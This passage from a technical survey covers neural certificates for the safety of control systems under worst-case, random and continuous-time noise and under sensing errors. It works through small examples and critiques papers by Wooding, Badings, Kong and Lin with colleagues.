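For δ = 0.25, this allows every interval from [−0.5, 0.5] to [−1.5, 1.5]. The largest just covers the starting states, so the proof holds for disturbances of up to 0.25. Beyond that the system itself is unsafe, because a constant disturbance slightly above 0.25 drives the state from 1.5 past 3. When δ exceeds 0.5, no interval is invariant, and a constant disturbance of size δ drives the system out of the safe set from every state.

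With δ = 0.25, every trajectory that starts strictly inside the larger interval, [−1.5, 1.5], approaches the smaller one, [−0.5, 0.5], whatever the disturbances are. If the state starts at 1.5, a constant disturbance of 0.25 keeps it there. Serry and colleagues estimate the larger kind of set when the smaller kind is known. They track the set of all states that the disturbances could produce, train a network on an equation that links each such set to the next, and verify the result with α,β-CROWN or dReal.

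The α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues gives a condition for level sets. With w as an extra input, the verifier proves that

V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w)

for every x with V(x) ≤ ρ and every permitted w, where ψ(w) measures the size of the disturbance and never exceeds ν. If ν ≤ κρ, then V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ, so no disturbance can push the state out. As in the undisturbed case, the verifier also has to show that x' stays in the box it examines. In the example, V = |x|, ψ = |w| and ρ = 1.5 allow κ = 1/6, because a step from 1.5 without disturbance ends at 1.25. The condition then tolerates ν = 0.25, the exact limit.

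This approach keeps the model and adds a bound on how far the real system may deviate from it. The bound can cover both modelling errors and disturbances such as wind. Measurements can show that the bound is too small but can't prove that it is large enough, since next year's strongest gust may exceed this year's. An engineer can still choose a generous bound and see from the proof how much it shrinks the invariant set.

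### Returning after several steps

An ordinary barrier function must not rise when it is close to its threshold, and many methods don't allow it to rise at all. This rules out some simple sets. For example, a closed loop that rotates the plane by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a tenth moves the corner (1, 1) of the square with sides at ±1 to (0, 1.273), outside the square. But two steps rotate the plane by 90 degrees and map the square onto a smaller copy of itself, 0.81 times as wide. A trajectory that starts in the square is therefore back inside at every second step, and in between neither coordinate exceeds 1.273 in absolute value.

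Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, use barrier functions that allow such excursions. Let f be one step of the closed loop and fᵏ be k steps. For some k and some ε ≥ 0, the function B must satisfy four conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
2. B(x) > (k − 1)ε for every unsafe state.
3. B(f(x)) ≤ B(x) + ε wherever B(x) ≤ (k − 1)ε.
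4. B(fᵏ(x)) ≤ B(x) wherever B(x) ≤ 0.

The system starts with B ≤ 0, and by condition 4 it has B ≤ 0 again after k steps, 2k steps and so on. Between those times it takes at most k − 1 steps, each raising B by at most ε, so B never exceeds (k − 1)ε and the system never reaches an unsafe state. With k = 1 and ε = 0, these are the ordinary conditions.

For the rotation, take k = 2 and B = max(|x₁|, |x₂|) − 1. When k is 2, condition 3 only has to hold where B ≤ 0, and there a step raises B by at most 0.273. The proof therefore works if every unsafe state has a coordinate larger than 1.273 in absolute value. If states with a coordinate above 1.2 were unsafe, the proof would fail, as it should, because the corner does reach such states.

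This example also has an ordinary inductive invariant, the eight-pointed star formed by the square and its image after one step. In general, the states with B ≤ 0 and everything they reach in the next k − 1 steps form an inductive invariant. With k-induction, nobody has to describe this set, but the verifier's formula is longer because it has to cover k steps of the closed loop.

### A recording in place of the equations

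Wooding and colleagues also do without the plant's equations. They assume that the closed loop has the form

x' = A·D(x),

where D(x) is a known list of N functions of the state, called a dictionary, and A is an unknown matrix. Every recorded step gives one equation A·D(x) = x'. If the lists D(x) from N recorded steps are linearly independent, these equations determine A exactly.

Three recorded states are enough to find the matrix A for the rotation, whose dictionary consists of x₁ and x₂. If the states are (1, 0), (0.636, 0.636) and (0, 0.81), the first step maps (1, 0) to (0.636, 0.636). The second maps (0.636, 0.636) to (0, 0.81), so by linearity (1, 1) maps to (0, 1.273). Subtracting the image of (1, 0) gives (−0.636, 0.636) as the image of (0, 1). The images of (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the columns of A.

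Counterexample-guided training then uses the recovered model in place of the true one. The learner computes where sampled states go after one step and after k steps, and trains a small network B to satisfy the four conditions. An SMT solver then checks whether B satisfies them.

The three test systems have two state variables each:

| System | Functions in the dictionary | Recorded states | k | Hidden neurons in B | Accepted in round |
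|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Pendulum | 4 | 5 | 2 | 32 | 8 |
| With exponential and squared sine terms | 6 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Wooding and colleagues then tested each finished function against the ordinary condition, and the solver found a violation every time. They conclude that k-induction can find certificates where the ordinary method fails. But they tested only functions trained for the relaxed conditions, so a function trained for the ordinary condition might still have passed.

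More seriously, the theorem assumes that the system never leaves the region the solver examines, here the square with sides at ±2. All three systems can leave it, and the proofs cover each trajectory only until it does. The third system leaves after 11 steps from the starting state (1.5, −1). With the pendulum equations printed in the paper, the velocity nearly doubles at every step, so the system leaves the square within two steps from every starting state. Also, none of the three systems contains a neural policy; the only networks are the barrier functions.

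The dictionary and the noise-free recording replace the known model. A computer can check whether the recorded lists are linearly independent, but not whether the dictionary is complete. Suppose someone records the one-dimensional example without disturbance, starting from 1, and uses a dictionary that contains only x. The recording 1, 0.5, 0.25 fits x' = 0.5x exactly, and under that model the whole safe set [−3, 3] is invariant. But the policy reaches its limit beyond 1, so a system at 2.5 actually leaves the safe set. Adding ReLU(x − 1) to the dictionary would reveal the gap, because this function is zero throughout the recording and the independence test would therefore fail. Further recordings can reveal a missing function only if they include states where that function affects the dynamics. Real sensors are also noisy. Wooding and colleagues cite existing work that could extend the method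 to noisy data, but they test it only on noise-free data.

### Random disturbances

Worst-case bounds can be too pessimistic for random disturbances. Suppose w in the one-dimensional example is +0.6 or −0.6 with equal probability at every step. No interval is invariant, since 0.6 exceeds 0.5. But the system fails only after an unlucky run of pushes in the same direction, so a useful guarantee here has to be probabilistic.

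Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, build on a function known as a reach-avoid supermartingale. To prove that the system reaches a target without entering an unsafe state with probability at least p, a function V that is never negative must meet three conditions:

1. V(x) ≤ 1 for every starting state.
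2. V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) for every unsafe state.
3. At every state outside the target with V(x) < 1/(1 − p), the average of V over the possible next states is at most V(x) − ε, for some fixed ε > 0.

V behaves like a gambler's money in an unfavourable game. A gambler who starts with one coin and cannot go into debt reaches five coins with probability at most 1/5, because otherwise the gambler would hold more than one coin on average. The fixed drop ε ensures that the game ends.

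For the coin-flip disturbance, suppose the system starts with |x| ≤ 0.8 and the target is |x| ≤ 0.7. Let V = x²/0.64, which is at most 1 at the start and reaches 5 at |x| = 1.79. Between 0.7 and 1.79, V falls on average at every step, because the policy reduces x² by more than the 0.36 that the noise adds on average. So the system reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/5, or 80%. The true probability is about 99%. The bound is low partly because every state beyond 1.79 is counted as a failure.

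High probabilities make V steep. For p = 99.9999%, V has to rise from 1 at the starting states to a million at the unsafe ones. The verifier checks a grid of points and uses a limit on the steepness of V to cover the states between them, so a steep V needs a very fine grid. Badings and colleagues therefore train W = ln V, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. Condition 3 then concerns the logarithm of the average of e^W, and e^W is a certificate of the original kind. In one numerical example with p = 99.99%, the new condition allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension.

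They also compute tighter limits on the steepness of a network. The usual method multiplies the limits of the individual layers, as if all layers could reach their worst case at once. For a small example network, the usual method gives 10, while the new method gives 4, the exact value.

The learner trains the policy and the certificate together on counterexamples from the verifier. Both networks have three hidden layers of 128 neurons. For each of four tasks with two state variables, the table shows the highest probability that each method proved and its average time. A task counts as solved if at least eight of ten runs finished within 30 minutes.

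| Task | Without the two improvements | With both |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 99.9% (699 s) | 99.9999% (42 s) |
| Linear system, harder layout | none | 99.9999% (175 s) |
| Pendulum | 80% (721 s) | 99.9999% (137 s) |
| Collision avoidance | 80% (252 s) | 99.9999% (137 s) |

With three state variables, the method proved 99.9999% for one task and 99.99% for another. With four, it proved 99.99% within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten runs.

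These guarantees still depend on an ordinary invariant, a region that the system cannot leave under any disturbance. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification in Stochastic Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) states the theorem for such a region, and Badings and colleagues include the same requirement in their definition of the plant.

These proofs also assume a known plant and bounded noise with a known distribution. Engineers can estimate the distribution from data, but a safety probability such as 99.9999% depends on the rarest noise values. Checking that probability directly with 95% confidence would take about three million test runs without a failure. If the plant changes later, the proof no longer applies as it stands. *VeRecycle* (2025) looks for the part of an existing guarantee that still holds after such a change.

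### Noise in continuous time

Continuous-time models often describe noise as Brownian motion, which is unbounded. If such noise acts on the state everywhere, no bounded set is invariant. In *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025) introduced neural certificates for systems with Brownian noise. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) extended them to systems with more state variables and also trained policies.

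For a system dx = f(x, π(x))dt + g(x)dw, the average of V changes at the rate

∇V · f + ½ Σ (ggᵀ)ᵢⱼ ∂²V/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

The first term is the usual rate of change of V along a trajectory. The second accounts for the noise, which raises the average of a function that curves upward. For V = x² in one variable, this term equals g². The sum of the two terms must be negative outside the target and the unsafe set. Since the formula contains second derivatives, V cannot be a ReLU network.

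Kong and colleagues train on guaranteed bounds over cells of the state space until the loss is zero, as in the set-based training of barrier functions. All their proofs obtained this way establish a probability of at least 95%. Among systems with a fixed policy or no control, the largest they certified has five state variables and took 32 hours. The older method of Neustroev and colleagues ran out of memory at three state variables, but it was faster on a pendulum with two, taking 129 seconds against 423.

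They also trained policies and certificates together for four systems with two or three variables. The hardest system, a tilt-rotor aircraft that has to go from near-hover to forward flight, took 23 hours.

For systems with up to ten variables, they replace the cells with random samples. They fix all layers of V except the last, and a linear program chooses the last layer's weights so that the conditions hold at a million sampled states. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, the conditions then hold everywhere except on a small part of the state space. For the system with ten variables, this took 94 seconds and gave a probability of 99.9994%.

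That probability applies only if the conditions also hold in the remaining part, which the method does not prove. This part makes up at most 0.013% of the sampling distribution, but if the samples are uniform, a cube with that share of the volume is 41% as wide as the whole region in every dimension. The result is good evidence that the certificate is nearly valid, but much weaker than the proofs over cells.

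### Errors in the observed state

A policy acts on sensor readings, which may differ from the true state. If the error is e, the action is π(x + e), so the error disturbs the system only through the policy. The sets most robust to sensing errors may therefore differ from those most robust to direct disturbances. In the one-dimensional example without other disturbances, [−2, 2] remains invariant for any sensing error of up to 1, because the reading at x = 2 is then at least 1 and the policy still pushes back with full strength. The interval [−1.5, 1.5] tolerates errors of only up to 0.75, because a reading of 0.7 at x = 1.5 would produce too weak a push. This smaller interval was the more robust of the two to direct disturbances.

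Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, treat the error as an opponent who chooses it anew at every instant, within fixed bounds. Let h be a function that is at least 0 on the unsafe states and negative elsewhere. W(x, t) is the highest value of h that the opponent can bring about between time t and the final time T, starting from x. At time T, W equals h. Working backwards from there, with the paper's sign reversed, W satisfies

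max(∂W/∂t + maxₑ ∇W · f(x, π(x + e)), h − W) = 0.

In the inner maximum, the opponent chooses the error that raises W fastest, and the term h − W keeps W from falling below h. A program solves the equation on a grid of states. The system stays safe until T from every state where W is negative at the start.

If the policy has a simple formula, the program can find the worst error exactly. For a neural policy, α,β-CROWN computes the range of actions the network could output for any reading within the error bounds. The opponent may then choose any action in that range, which is conservative but sound.

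In the first test, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A network estimates its sideways position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula uses these estimates to steer. Lin and colleagues took the error bounds from a test set of simulated images. With bounds covering 99.68% of the observed errors, they verified 20 seconds of taxiing that starts on the centreline. With bounds covering 99.7%, the original controller failed, but other settings of its two parameters passed.

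About three test images in a thousand have larger errors, and the proof doesn't cover a run that includes one. Taxiing for 20 seconds at ten images per second uses 200 images, so if the errors were independent, almost half of all runs would include at least one such image.

The second test uses a rover that drives around obstacles in the dark. With its headlights off, its position error can grow by 0.1 metres per second along each axis. Lin and colleagues computed which starting states were unsafe over periods of up to five seconds, for a planning controller and for a network that imitates it. The unsafe set was larger for the network, partly because the bounds computed for the network were loose. They used the results to decide when the rover must switch on its lights. For the planning controller, 10,000 simulations with random errors from each grid state missed many of the unsafe states.

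On a simplified rover task, the reachability tool NNV produced unsafe sets 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as those from the new method, and the ratio grew with the time horizon. NNV took 15 minutes, compared with 27 seconds for the new method.

These guarantees hold only until time T, so they do not provide an invariant. If the error bounds stay constant and a longer horizon removes no more states from the safe region, that region is robustly invariant. The rover does not meet these conditions while its lights are off, because its errors grow. The grid also introduces numerical errors. Serry and colleagues object to earlier grid methods for a related problem because nobody had bounded such errors, and the same objection applies here. A grid with 100 points per dimension is practical for only a few variables.

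The proof assumes a bound on the estimation error instead of perfect knowledge of the state. Because the opponent may choose any error within the bound, the proof also covers an attacker who manipulates the estimate by no more than that amount. It covers an attacker who alters the camera images only if someone first proves how far an altered image can shift the estimate. Even without an attacker, fog or a new runway may cause errors larger than the bound, which comes from test images. An operator can check the estimates against a more accurate sensor during trials, but only under the conditions of those trials.
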